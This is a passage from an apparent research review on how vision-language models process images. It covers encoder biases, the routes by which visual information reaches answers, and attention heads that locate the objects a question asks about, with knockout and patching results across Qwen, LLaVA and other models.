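| OpenCLIP, smaller (B/32) | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP, larger (L/14) | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 3.8 |

Position alone seems to explain only a small part of the gap in photographs. It may matter more when two objects compete, which the grid test could not show because each image contains just one. The grid test was also very hard at this size. The four models averaged 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% at the edge, and such low scores limited how large the difference could be.

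To find out what was missing, Chew and colleagues broke the summary vector down into a weighted sum of word vectors:

minimise ‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight at least 0

Here x is the image's summary vector, the columns of C are CLIP's text vectors for candidate words, and w holds the words' weights. The second term penalises the total weight, so only a few words keep a weight above zero. For a photograph of a table and a dog, with the dog in the centre, "table" had a weight of 0.121, "dog" 0.034 and "puppy" 0.018. With the dog at the edge, the weight of "table" rose to 0.145 and both dog words disappeared from the top of the list.

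Chew and colleagues say such concepts vanish, but the penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, so the dog may still be represented, only more weakly. They also report that in the grid images, an object's weight and rank fell as it moved away from the centre.

They place the cause in the step that pools the patches into one vector. In one photograph, the summary token's last-layer attention fell mainly on a table, while patch tokens also attended to a bottle and a socket. Their remedy needs no retraining. It removes the weight that the summary token gives to itself in the last layer and rescales the weights on the patches:

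new weight on patch j = A₀ⱼ / Σₖ A₀ₖ

A₀ⱼ is the summary token's original weight on patch j, and the sum is over all patches. Off-centre accuracy rose from 31.9% to 49.2% in the smaller OpenAI model, but only from 76.7% to 77.3% in the larger one. The average gain across four models was 8.9 points. In the grid test, the gap stayed the same.

The remedy leaves the ratio of central to edge attention unchanged. If the summary token's attention weights were 0.5 on itself, 0.4 on the centre and 0.1 on the edge, the remedy raises the last two to 0.8 and 0.2, so the centre still gets four times as much. The gains therefore support the idea that pooling loses information, but they are weak evidence that a central focus causes the loss. The bias also appears in models that pool without a summary token.

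Another remedy is to draw red boxes around the objects that a detector finds. This raised accuracy on off-centre objects by 7.7 points on average, though one model gained 40 points and another lost 10.

### The first sentence of a caption

Training captions mention objects in an order related to their size. Abbasi and colleagues analysed 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, a large web collection, and found that most captions mentioned the largest object early.

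CLIP's text encoder gives extra weight to whatever comes first in a caption. For captions that listed four objects, the text vector was closest to the first object in 44 to 71% of cases. Two text encoders trained without images were closest to the last object slightly more often than to the first, which suggests that training with images contributes to the bias. The bias also grew as training went from 2 to 10 billion examples. Abbasi and colleagues argue that the image encoder's size bias passes to the text encoder during training, though their evidence is mostly correlational.

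Lavoie and colleagues found a similar bias between sentences. They measured how often CLIP-type models matched a detailed caption with its image. Swapping the caption's first two sentences lowered accuracy in all four models, by 8.5 points in SigLIP2, a later encoder from Google. Starting the caption with "This is a photo." also lowered accuracy, although it added no information about the picture.

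Fine-tuning on long captions did not fix the problem. In Long-CLIP, a model trained this way, swapping the first and fourth sentences of the caption lowered the score by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1. The swap is the cleaner test because deletion also removes information.

Lavoie and colleagues trace the bias to the training captions. CLIP was trained mostly on short captions, and long captions usually open with a sentence that summarizes the scene. That sentence is often enough to identify the right image, so the model can do well in training while making little use of the rest. When they removed the opening sentence during training, sampled from the remaining sentences and added padding in front, the model matched long captions to images better and depended less on sentence order.

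A vision-language model does not use CLIP's text encoder, so this bias can't affect its descriptions directly. It could affect them indirectly, because CLIP's image encoder was trained to match the text encoder's vectors. If a caption mentions a dog only in its fourth sentence, that training probably does little to make the image encoder represent the dog. This is an inference, since Lavoie and colleagues tested how images and captions match, not what individual image tokens contain.

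### How position embeddings create a direction

An encoder can also learn to treat left and right differently. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, traced how this happens in a model small enough to analyze in detail. Their images were rows of ten pixels, with a number for each kind of object and zero for the background. The captions had the form "17 is on the left of 19". They trained the model contrastively on pairs drawn from 15 kinds of object, then tested it on pairs drawn from five others, which had appeared in training only on their own.

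The simplified image encoder has one layer with four attention heads. Each pixel's input is the sum of a content vector e and a position embedding p, a learned vector for its place in the row. The main part of the summary token's attention score for pixel j then splits into four terms:

(e₀ + p₀)W(eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = e₀Weⱼᵀ + e₀Wpⱼᵀ + p₀Weⱼᵀ + p₀Wpⱼᵀ

The index 0 stands for the summary token, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The term e₀Weⱼᵀ depends on which object is at pixel j, while e₀Wpⱼᵀ depends only on the pixel's position and, in one head, rises steadily from left to right.

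Suppose the content term is 1.0 for object 17 and 1.4 for object 19, the place term adds 0.2 per pixel, and the other two terms are zero. With object 17 at pixel 3 and object 19 at pixel 7, object 17 scores 1.6 and object 19 scores 2.8. If they swap places, object 17 scores 2.4 and object 19 scores 2.0. The right-hand object gets more attention both times, even though the head's content term is higher for object 19.

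The other three heads attended more often to the left-hand object. Since different heads collect information from different sides, the summary vector can distinguish "17 left of 19" from "19 left of 17". When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the place term, accuracy on new pairs fell to about 50%. The model still identified which two objects were present but did no better than chance on their order. Models that had failed to generalise lacked the left-to-right slope.

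The same slope appeared with images of four by four pixels, where one model reached 98% on new pairs. Yamamoto and colleagues leave open whether large encoders trained on photographs work this way. The model needs the directional preference here to tell left from right. The preference doesn't determine which side a description would start from, because the same layer contains heads with opposite preferences.

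### From one summary vector to all the image tokens

Most of these biases concern CLIP's summary vector, but a vision-language model receives a vector for every patch or small block of patches. Information from the dog's patches can therefore reach the backbone even if pooling would have lost it. In the 2024 probing study, objects missing from the caption were easier to identify from averaged image tokens (93%) than from the summary vector (87%).

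The language backbone can also make up for a weak image encoding. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention in three CLIP-based models. They found that CLIP's vectors already held information about objects in a form the backbone could read. When the image tokens had exchanged less information with each other, the backbone largely recovered the lost performance.

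The encoder's limits still matter. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) examined LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose developers had continued training the SigLIP encoder together with the rest of the model. The resulting vectors held less visual information than the original encoder's. The backbone improved these vectors, but they still did worse than the original SigLIP's on three of six probing tasks, all of which involved marking out regions of an image.

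Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found in *Where To Look?* that the image tokens with the greatest causal effect often lay outside the region in question, so a strong token over the dog doesn't always drive the answer.

Some vision-language models, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no separate image encoder and so can't inherit these biases from one. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compared how well models with and without an encoder predicted text that accompanied images. When the researchers shuffled the images, the two types did about equally well on five of six kinds of image. The encoder therefore helped mainly with layout, above all with reading text within pictures.

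### Information that the backbone leaves unused

A model's answer may not reflect visual information that its encoder represents well. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025, *Hidden in plain sight*) compared open vision-language models with their image encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth or finding matching points in two pictures. Reading answers directly from the encoders' vectors worked far better than using the full models, which often scored close to chance.

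Fu and colleagues tested where the models went wrong. Probes at every layer gave accuracy similar to the encoder's, so the information had not been lost along the way. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. When they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately, training the backbone helped most. The comparison between the full model and the encoder readout is not entirely even, because only the full model has to understand a written question and choose a lettered answer.

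*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL's answers barely changed when the image was altered. For each of six models, a linear probe on the model's own encoder distinguished the altered images from the originals with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the models' answers rarely changed. The paper reports a gap of 66 to 71 points between the probe's accuracy and the share of answers that changed. This overstates the difference, because a probe that guesses between two options is right half the time. The results from the other five models are more informative than Qwen3-VL's, because the researchers selected the cases for Qwen3-VL's lack of response.

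The unused information can persist well into the backbone. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks and could read the evidence for the right answer from intermediate layers, where it still had little effect on the output. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, made such evidence more conspicuous by using attention in the deeper layers to find the relevant part of an image and masking to highlight it. This improved accuracy without retraining in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

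## When the model consults the image and when text takes over

When a user shows a model a photograph of a bedroom and asks whether the door is to the left or the right of the bed, information from the image can reach the answer by two routes. On the direct route, the token from which the model generates its answer attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question tokens attend to the image tokens first, and the answer's token then gets the information from the question tokens. The second route is possible because the question usually follows the image, so the causal mask lets every question token attend to the whole image.

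### Layer stages in the LLaVA models

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), traced both routes in four LLaVA models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used six types of question about photographs, with about 920 of each on average, and analysed only those that a model answered correctly. They blocked one path at a time in a window of nine neighbouring layers, moved the window through the stack and recorded the change in the answer's probability:

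change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100%

Here p₁ is the probability in the ordinary run and p₂ is the probability after blocking. If an answer's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.36, the change is −60%.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability at two depths. Blocking this attention in roughly the first five layers lowered the probability by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% for four of the six question types and by less for the other two, which involved comparing objects or combining conditions.

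To find out what information moved at each depth, the researchers separated the patches over the objects in the question from all the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first fall, and blocking the objects' patches caused most of the second. The question tokens therefore seem to receive information about the scene as a whole first, and about the door and the bed some layers later. The two blocks differ in size, though, because an object usually covers fewer patches than its surroundings. In the 7B version of the model, the first stage depended less on the surroundings.

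In the middle layers, information passed from the question's tokens to the answer's token. Blocking that path lowered the answer's probability by up to 30%, while blocking the direct path from the image had little effect. When Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens, the right answer appeared in lower case about halfway through the model's layers, and later layers replaced it with the capitalised form.

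### How the task and the prompt change the route

These results suggest that LLaVA answers mainly through the question tokens, but knockout can miss the path a model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues' patching test on Qwen3-VL-4B covered two tasks besides object naming. The table shows how often the model's answer followed the question tokens, which carried information from a second image, rather than the image tokens.

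| Task | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3% |
| Give an object's position relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Give an object's position in the image | 0% | 90% |

Unlike object names, relations between objects reached the answer through the question tokens. In single-layer patching, replacing the image tokens changed the answer at early layers but not after the middle layers, which had already passed the relation to the text.

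For questions about a single object's position, the route depended on the picture. The shape was alone on a white background, but the photographs often contained other objects. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a photograph the model may first have to find the object named in the question.

The route also depended on the prompt. The model used the direct route when asked for the shape in a single word, but when the prompt listed the permitted answers (circle, square, star and triangle), much of the information went through the text, with no loss of accuracy. Paraphrasing the prompt without adding such a list did not change the main route in any of the three tasks.

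This explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Half of the question types in the LLaVA study offered alternatives, as in "wood or metal?", and most of the others asked about positions or comparisons. Qwen3-VL-4B also tends to use the text for these kinds of questions. By contrast, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025), whose study Salazar and colleagues discuss, asked models to name objects and found a direct route.

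The choice of method explains some of the rest. On photographs, blocking the direct route in Qwen3-VL-4B changed accuracy by +1.4 percentage points for naming objects, −1.5 for relations and +3.6 for positions in the image. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 2.7, 34.9 and 18.3 points on the same tasks, respectively. Patching shows that the direct route is the usual one for naming objects, but it would seem irrelevant to all three tasks from these figures alone.

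When the researchers stopped the answer's token from attending to the question tokens, scores fell by at most 1.6 points, even for relations. It is unclear why the drop was so small. The information may have passed through formatting markers in the prompt, which the researchers had left unblocked, or the model may have switched to the direct route.

### Descriptions written without direct access

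Answers of one word may not be a good guide to how a model writes a whole description. Kaduri and colleagues asked for descriptions of 80 photographs, mainly from InternVL2-76B, which is much larger than most of the models in this field of research. They found the same trends in LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4 listed the objects in each original description and in the one the model wrote after a knockout, and the researchers compared the lists:

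F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original. Recall is the share of objects in the original that also appear in the new description.

When the tokens the model wrote could not attend to the image in any layer, the average F1 was 0.4. The model still named the main things in the scene, which it could only have got through the prompt's tokens, but it left out details and invented others. One photograph showed a US Marine in a white cap with a smartphone and a bottle of water. With that attention blocked, the model described a person in a dark outfit with sunglasses and a black cap. Three of the five objects it listed were among the original eight, so precision was 0.6, recall was 0.375 and F1 was 0.46.

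The opposite knockout did far more damage. When the prompt's tokens could not attend to the image, F1 fell to zero, even though the generated tokens could still attend to every patch. The model wrote that it could not describe images, or kept repeating "I'm sorry".

This might mean that the direct route alone is not enough to produce a description. But the model may instead have given the refusal it gives when a user forgets to attach a picture, and so never started a description. Salazar and colleagues applied a similar block to object naming, but they started the answer with "It is a", which makes a refusal unlikely, and accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. The model and task also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

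Kaduri and colleagues tested what information about an image the prompt's tokens contain. They had InternVL2 process an image with the prompt "describe the image", then answer yes/no questions using only the prompt's tokens. It answered 73.5% of questions about the type of scene correctly but only 46.7% of those about colour, where guessing would give 50%. When it could also use the 5% of image tokens with the highest attention, its colour score rose to 80%. The prompt's tokens seem to hold the gist of the image, while details such as colours have to come from the image tokens.

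Those details enter in the middle layers. When the model could use the image only in layers 20 to 40 of its 80, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. That is about the highest score possible in practice, because GPT-4's lists vary even when the descriptions are nearly identical. For objects that had disappeared under the first knockout, attention in the middle layers peaked within one image token of the object almost 73% of the time.

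### When direct access matters during writing

A model can draw on the image repeatedly while writing a long answer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested at which points in an answer Qwen2.5-VL-32B still needed the image. They let the model process the question normally, then blocked its attention to the image from a chosen point in the answer onwards.

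Blocking the model's access to the image after the question had no observed effect when the model had to count objects of one colour and answer immediately. The same block lowered accuracy when the model first had to reason step by step in up to 120 words. The loss was about two thirds as large if the block began after 32 tokens, and small if it began after 64. The results were similar for counting objects in photographs, although the loss disappeared sooner.

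The model seems to rely on the image when the text doesn't already contain the facts that the answer needs. In one test, the model first had to say which quarter of the image contained a certain object, such as a yellow star, and then how many green objects that quarter contained. A correct first answer, such as "lower left", doesn't include the colour information needed for the second. Blocking the image did not reduce accuracy when the prompt also listed every object with its colour, but it did when the list left out the colours.

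Text the model has already written can serve the same purpose as such a list. Osaka and colleagues timed the block separately for each response, either just before the model wrote the first colour of another object or just after it had written enough to settle the count. Only the early block lowered accuracy. They also replaced the image's stored keys and values with those of a picture with a different count. This moved answers towards the other picture's count only when it was done before the colours were in the text.

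Writing the colours down may not be why the model stopped needing the image, since it may already have settled on a number by then. The model's internal vectors can also carry different amounts of visual information for the same text. The researchers gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer twice, once with the question tokens able to attend to the image and once without. Blocking the image after those 64 tokens lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% when the question tokens had been able to attend to it, and from 80% to 66% when they had not.

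Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, looked at individual words. They paired a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle and asked the models to name the fruit, then solve the puzzle. They tested LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (3 and 7 billion), and averaged attention over all heads and layers.

Attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it gave the number. When the instruction asked for the solution first, the order of the peaks reversed, although the image and the puzzle were the same. Attention to the instruction rose as the model moved from one task to the other. Blocking the model's access to the instruction at that moment cut the share of responses with any answer to the puzzle from 84% to about 1% or less in the two models for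 which results were reported.

They then blocked attention to the image at particular words. The "direct" block stopped only the token that produces the fruit's name from attending to the image. The "total" block stopped every token after the image from attending to it at that step, which also removed the image information that the other text tokens had picked up. The table gives the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly.

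| Model | No block | Direct block at the name | Total block at the name | Total block at the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

The models could write "The fruit in the image is" without the image, but they needed it for the next word. In both 7B models, the total block did more damage than the direct block, as expected if earlier text tokens held part of the fruit's identity. The reverse was true of the smallest model, because the direct block more often led it to deny that there was a fruit or to answer with a word from the puzzle.

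### How answer options steer what the model takes from the image

If the prompt's text tokens collect visual information before the model answers, the prompt's wording could affect what they collect. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B with short videos and pairs of Italian captions. In each pair, one caption was true and the other differed from it in a single detail, such as whether a girl was upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise.

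The researchers stopped one part of the prompt at a time from attending to the video. On captions about causes, the two models' accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Part that could not attend to the video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction ("Choose the correct description") | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −4.9 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options | −15.5 | −12.6 |
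| Response | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The options absorbed nearly all of the relevant visual information, and nouns were consistently among the words most affected. This fits the finding that a list of permitted answers shifts object naming to the text-mediated route. It also suggests that tokens for "cockroach" and "loud noise" probably collect information relevant to those two explanations, so if the girl is upset for a third reason, the model may never bring it into the text.

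### What the model writes without the image

In the fruit experiment, Gupta and colleagues found four kinds of response to a total block on a model's access to the image.

Some answers were guesses based on language habits. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for 579 of the 927 photographs, only 72 of which showed bananas. Since it also often said "apple", it got some answers right by luck. The smallest model used words from the maths puzzle in about half of its responses, for example "the fruit in the image is money".

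Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that there was no fruit, or that the question was not applicable, for 410 photographs. The Qwen models could also recover, because the block covered only the name and they could use the image again afterwards. In one response, the model wrote that the fruit was "not oranges" and then described the image as a close-up of oranges. The scoring counted this as correct, so some of the accuracy that remained under the block came from later words.

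A model can also base its guesses on the earlier conversation. In the counting task of Osaka and colleagues, when the model lost access to the image both while processing the question and while answering, it often wrote "0" or stated that the object from the first question was the only one in that quarter. A reader could not tell such a statement from a real observation.

### An object that usually accompanies another

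Users often worry about a similar error that happens without intervention, in which a model mentions an object because it usually appears with another. In an invented example, a photograph shows a plate, a fork and a folded napkin, but no knife, and the model has written "The table is set with a plate, a fork and a".

Suppose the preceding words alone give "knife" a score of 3, "napkin" a score of 1 and all other words together a score of 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the model uses no information from the napkin's image tokens at this step, the probabilities stay the same and it writes "knife".

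Now suppose that it does collect information from the napkin, and that this adds 1.5 to the score for "napkin". The probabilities become 0.60 for "knife", 0.37 for "napkin" and 0.03 for the rest. Under greedy decoding, the model still writes "knife". In the first case it failed to look; in the second it looked, and the language habit overruled the image. (Real models don't add up text and image scores this neatly.)

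Both cases produce the same sentence but call for different remedies. More attention to the image would help most in the first case. In the second, information from the image has already reached the model but is too weak to outweigh the influence of text.

### Telling a failure to look from being overruled

An attention map can't show whether the model ignored the image or used it but gave more weight to the text. Removing the image can't either, because the model would still write "knife" in both cases. It is more useful to compare each word's probability with and without the image, as Xing and colleagues did for their heatmaps. In the example, adding the image leaves the probability of "knife" at 0.84 if the model ignored the image, but lowers it to 0.60 if the model used the image and gave more weight to the text.

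The clearest evidence that a model can fail to attend to the image comes from Gupta and colleagues' second task. Each image had a caption that got one spatial relation wrong, such as whether a zebra faces the photographer, and the model had to state both the relation in the image and the one in the caption. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mostly to the caption even while stating the relation in the image, and it got that relation right only 24.3% of the time.

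The researchers then multiplied the attention on the image by β at the first token of that relation and rescaled all the weights to sum to one. If the image's original share is α, its share grows by a factor of

γ = β / (1 − α + βα)

If the image's share is 0.05 and β is 20, γ is about 10.3, which raises the share to 0.51. Accuracy on the image's relation rose from 24.3% to 52.9% when γ was about 11 and the caption was boosted in the same way where the model had to report it. Boosting the image throughout the response lowered accuracy to 15.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already attended to the image at the right moment, gained only 3.6 points from the targeted boost.

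The image tokens must therefore have held information about the relation that LLaVA-OneVision had been leaving out. Because the attention weights sum to one, the boost also reduced attention to the caption, so some of the gain may come from weakening the influence of a misleading text. The work on attention sinks also showed that such a boost does not always help.

Some of the captions that Testa and colleagues used are about time, such as whether a girl hands over a pizza before or after cutting it. The results on these captions are evidence that text can overrule the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 77% of the time when asked to choose A or B. But when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two full sentences, the true one was more probable only 43% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B dropped from 73% to 44%. Both models could evidently do much better than their sentence probabilities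 suggest.

The captions' wording was at least partly responsible. When the true caption contained "while", Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred it in 13% of cases with the video and 12% without it. In the temporal items that the models got wrong, the logit lens showed that the true caption led at first and the false one overtook it only in late layers.

We would expect that pattern when the model uses the image but a language habit overrides it, though the true caption's early lead could also come from the text. To test this, researchers could make a swap like the one in the counting task, replacing the napkin's image tokens in the table example with those of a spoon and tracking the scores through the layers. If "spoon" gained on "knife" in the middle layers and lost ground later, the model would have used the image before the habit overrode it. If neither word's score changed, the model probably never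 used the image.

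## How the model locates the object it is asked about

A model must find the image tokens that cover an object before it can use them. When the question follows the image, this happens at the text tokens. Experiments on open models suggest that the model locates the object before it retrieves details such as its colour, its shape or the letter printed on it. The intermediate result is a pointer, an internal code that specifies a place in the image but not what is there.

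### Place before properties

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found this order in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose backbone has 28 layers. They showed the model six coloured shapes with a caption that described five of them, and the model had to describe the sixth. The prompt doesn't name the sixth shape, so the model has to identify which position holds the shape the caption left out.

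The researchers recorded the residual stream of the caption's last token for 7,200 such images. They plotted the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The vectors were grouped by the missing shape's position in layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. The vector for a purple star at the top left would therefore lie close to those for other top-left shapes at layer 19, and close to those for purple stars in other positions at layer 25.

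Like a probe, such a plot can't show that the model uses the information, so Assouel and colleagues then used activation patching on images with only two objects. For example, if the image has a red circle on the left and a blue square on the right, and the prompt is "This is an image with a red circle and a", the model should continue with "blue".

In the first test, the researchers ran the model on a second image with the two objects swapped, then copied the output of an attention head at the last token into the original run. In the second image, the object still to be described is on the left. If the head's output encodes "left", the model will take the colour from the left of the original image and answer "red". If the output encodes "blue", the answer will stay "blue". The heads that shifted the answer to "red" were mostly in layers 18 to 21. The researchers call these position ID heads,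 because "position ID" is their term for a pointer.

In the second test, a green triangle replaced the blue square in the same position. A head that encodes only position has the same output in both runs, so copying that output changes nothing. Copying the output of a head that encodes the object's properties should change the answer to "green". Most of these property heads were in layers 21 to 27, just after the first group.

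If place and content are separate codes, it should also be possible to move one without the other. Assouel and colleagues tried this on the keys of the image tokens. They used four shapes in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one of them. For two places A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many images, so that colours and shapes cancelled out and mainly the difference in place remained:

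D = average(x_B − x_A)

They added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. Suppose keys had just two entries, one for place and one for content, and that place A is 1 and place B is 4, so D is (3, 0). A red star at A with the key (1, 5) becomes (4, 5), and a blue circle at B with the key (4, 2) becomes (1, 2). A query that looks for place A now matches the blue circle. (Real keys have many more entries and do not divide so neatly.)

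When the researchers made this swap in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The swap was much less effective before layer 21, which fits the idea that the model uses the pointer to read properties only in the later layers. These results come from one model, tested on shapes on grids.

### Working out what a patch carried

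In the caption task, an attention head can carry a location or a set of properties. But a model that answers a question must also represent the user's request and the layout of the objects, and an activation patch could transfer either of these instead. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which each of these possibilities leads to a different answer.

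They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with one shape and a capital letter inside it, and asked "What is the letter inside the star?" They started the model's reply with "Answer:", so the colon is the token from which the model produces the letter. Each experiment patches internal states from one run, the source, into another, the target. The two strips have the same four shapes in a different order and eight different letters, and the two questions ask about different shapes. An invented pair that follows these rules looks like this:

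| Run | Question | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Star | Heart, M | Star, B | Circle, F | Square, H |
| Source | Heart | Square, V | Circle, W | Star, G | Heart, N |

Left alone, the target run answers B and the source run answers N. After a patch, the target's answer shows what the patch carried:

| What the patch carried | How the target run continues | Answer |
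|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | Finds its own star in panel 2 | B |
| The source's finished answer | Copies the letter | N |
| The source's pointer, "panel 4" | Reads panel 4 of its own strip | H |
| The source's request, "heart" | Finds its own heart in panel 1 | M |
| The source's layout, "the star is in panel 3" | Reads panel 3 of its own strip | F |

The target run is likely to answer H only if it has received a location, because the source strip has no H and the H in the target strip is inside a square, a shape that neither question mentions.

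The researchers first replaced the whole residual stream at the colon, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20 of 36, the target kept its own answer in at least 99.6% of cases. In layers 23 to 29, the most common result was the one corresponding to H, peaking at 78.6% at layer 24. From layer 30 on, the target copied the source's letter in at least 95% of cases. Like Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B thus has a place at the answer position first and the content a few layers later.

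### Binding heads match the request to a place

The pointer was at one earlier token, the word for the shape. To find out how it gets there, Gandikota and colleagues patched each of the model's 1,152 attention heads at that word and ranked them by how far they moved the answer towards the source's panel. They ranked the heads on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to patch, and tested the chosen heads on 500 new pairs. Patching 16 heads in layers 15 to 21, which they call binding heads, moved the answer to the source's panel in 85.9% of cases. Patching 16 randomly chosen heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%.

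Patching the parts of the attention computation separately showed how the match works. In the table, the second column gives an example answer, and the third gives the share of cases with that kind of answer.

| Copied from the source run at the shape word | Answer in the example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the 16 binding heads | H | 85.9% |
| Queries of 8 heads | M | 81.0% |
| Image keys for 8 heads | F | 83.1% |
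| Queries and image keys of both sets (10 heads) | H | 95.0% |
| Image values for the 16 binding heads | B | 95.4% |

One binding head at the word "star" in the target run shows why, if we treat each panel as a single image token. The query encodes a search for a star, and each key encodes the shape in its panel. If the star's panel, panel 2, scores 4 and the others score 0, the softmax gives panel 2 a weight of 0.95 and each of the others about 0.02, so the head collects almost all its information from panel 2.

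With the source's query, the head attends to the heart, which is in panel 1 of the target, so the model answers M. With the source's keys, the query still matches the star, but those keys place the star in panel 3, so the model answers F. With both, the query matches the heart, which the source's keys place in panel 4, so the model answers H.

In the last row of the table, the values come from the source's panel 2, which holds a circle and a W, yet the model still answers B. If the binding heads had collected the letter itself, the model would have answered W. The values must therefore carry the position the two panels share.

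The information that identifies the requested object comes from much earlier layers. Replacing the first feed-forward network's output at the shape word with the output from the source run was enough to make the target run answer the source's question in 98.3% of cases.

The same heads also worked for other kinds of request. When the question asked for the letter "inside the red circle" or "next to the cat", their outputs moved the pointer in 96.9% of cases. In two-word requests, such as "the red star" in a strip that also had a red circle and a blue star, the colour and shape words contributed separately. Patching the queries at the colour word changed the colour the model looked for in 78.6% of cases, and patching them at the shape word changed the shape in 85.9%.

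### Relay heads carry the pointer to the answer

At this stage the pointer is at the word "star", but the model produces its answer at the colon, eight tokens later, so some heads at the colon must retrieve the pointer. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 such heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, and named them relay heads. When these heads received the source's values from the shape word and the tokens after it, the target answered from the source's panel in 87.5% of cases.

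This could have moved something other than the pointer, because the source's text tokens also contain its request. So the researchers made an intermediate run, identical to the target except for the outputs of the binding heads at the shape word. They gave the relay heads in an otherwise unchanged target run the values from this intermediate run, and the answer moved to the source's panel in 89.0% of cases. In the reverse test, they kept the patch on the binding heads but gave the relay heads the target's original values, and the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases.

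In the example, the first layer encodes the word "star" as a description of the object to find. In layers 15 to 21, the binding heads at that word match this description against the keys of the image tokens and write "panel 2" into the word's residual stream. Relay heads then copy this code to the colon, mostly in layers 19 to 23. Other heads use it to read the B from panel 2, and by layer 30 the colon's residual stream contains the letter itself.

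When the relay heads could take the source's values from the shape word alone, the answer changed in only 47.3% of cases, so part of the pointer passes through the tokens between the shape word and the colon. The relay heads were still hard to replace in this model. With their attention to the text blocked, the model kept its right answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when random heads were blocked instead.

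This path combines the text-mediated route with the direct one. The model gets the place through a word in the question, but it can get the letter directly from the image tokens. This is consistent with Salazar and colleagues' finding that information about relations between objects passes through the text, while object names usually don't.

### Spare routes and other models

Binding heads were less essential than relay heads. When Gandikota and colleagues kept the binding heads and two related heads from attending to the image at the shape word, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly in 84.9% of cases. Blocking every head at that word lowered the figure to 40.4%. The 16 heads are enough to move the pointer, but the model can evidently resolve it using other heads.

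How much the model depends on these heads varies with its size. The researchers repeated the search in three other Qwen3-VL models. The table gives percentages of cases, and in the last two rows a low figure means the heads were necessary.

| Test | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads patched, answer moves to source's panel | 86.0 | 93.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| Relay heads patched, answer moves to source's panel | 84.5 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 84.0 |
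| Binding heads blocked from the image, right answer kept | 12.0 | 57.5 | 84.9 | 100.0 |
| Relay heads blocked from the text, right answer kept | 3.0 | 28.0 | 7.8 | 100.0 |

At every model size, a small set of attention heads can redirect the model. But in the 32B model, disabling either set has no effect, so other heads must be able to perform the same function. This is consistent with the redundancy that Kim and colleagues found in larger models.

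Outside the Qwen3-VL family, the evidence is mixed. Patching the residual stream at the colon moved the answer to the source's panel in 84.0% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 68.0% in Pixtral-12B and 65.5% in InternVL3-8B, but only 38.5% in Idefics3-8B and 30.5% in Gemma-3-12B, where chance is 25%. Gandikota and colleagues still conclude that all these models resolve the pointer at the shape word, partly because each lost 69 to 80% of its answers when later tokens could not attend to that word. That test is weak support, because blocking attention to the word "star" removes the information about which shape the user asked for, whether or not the word also holds a pointer.

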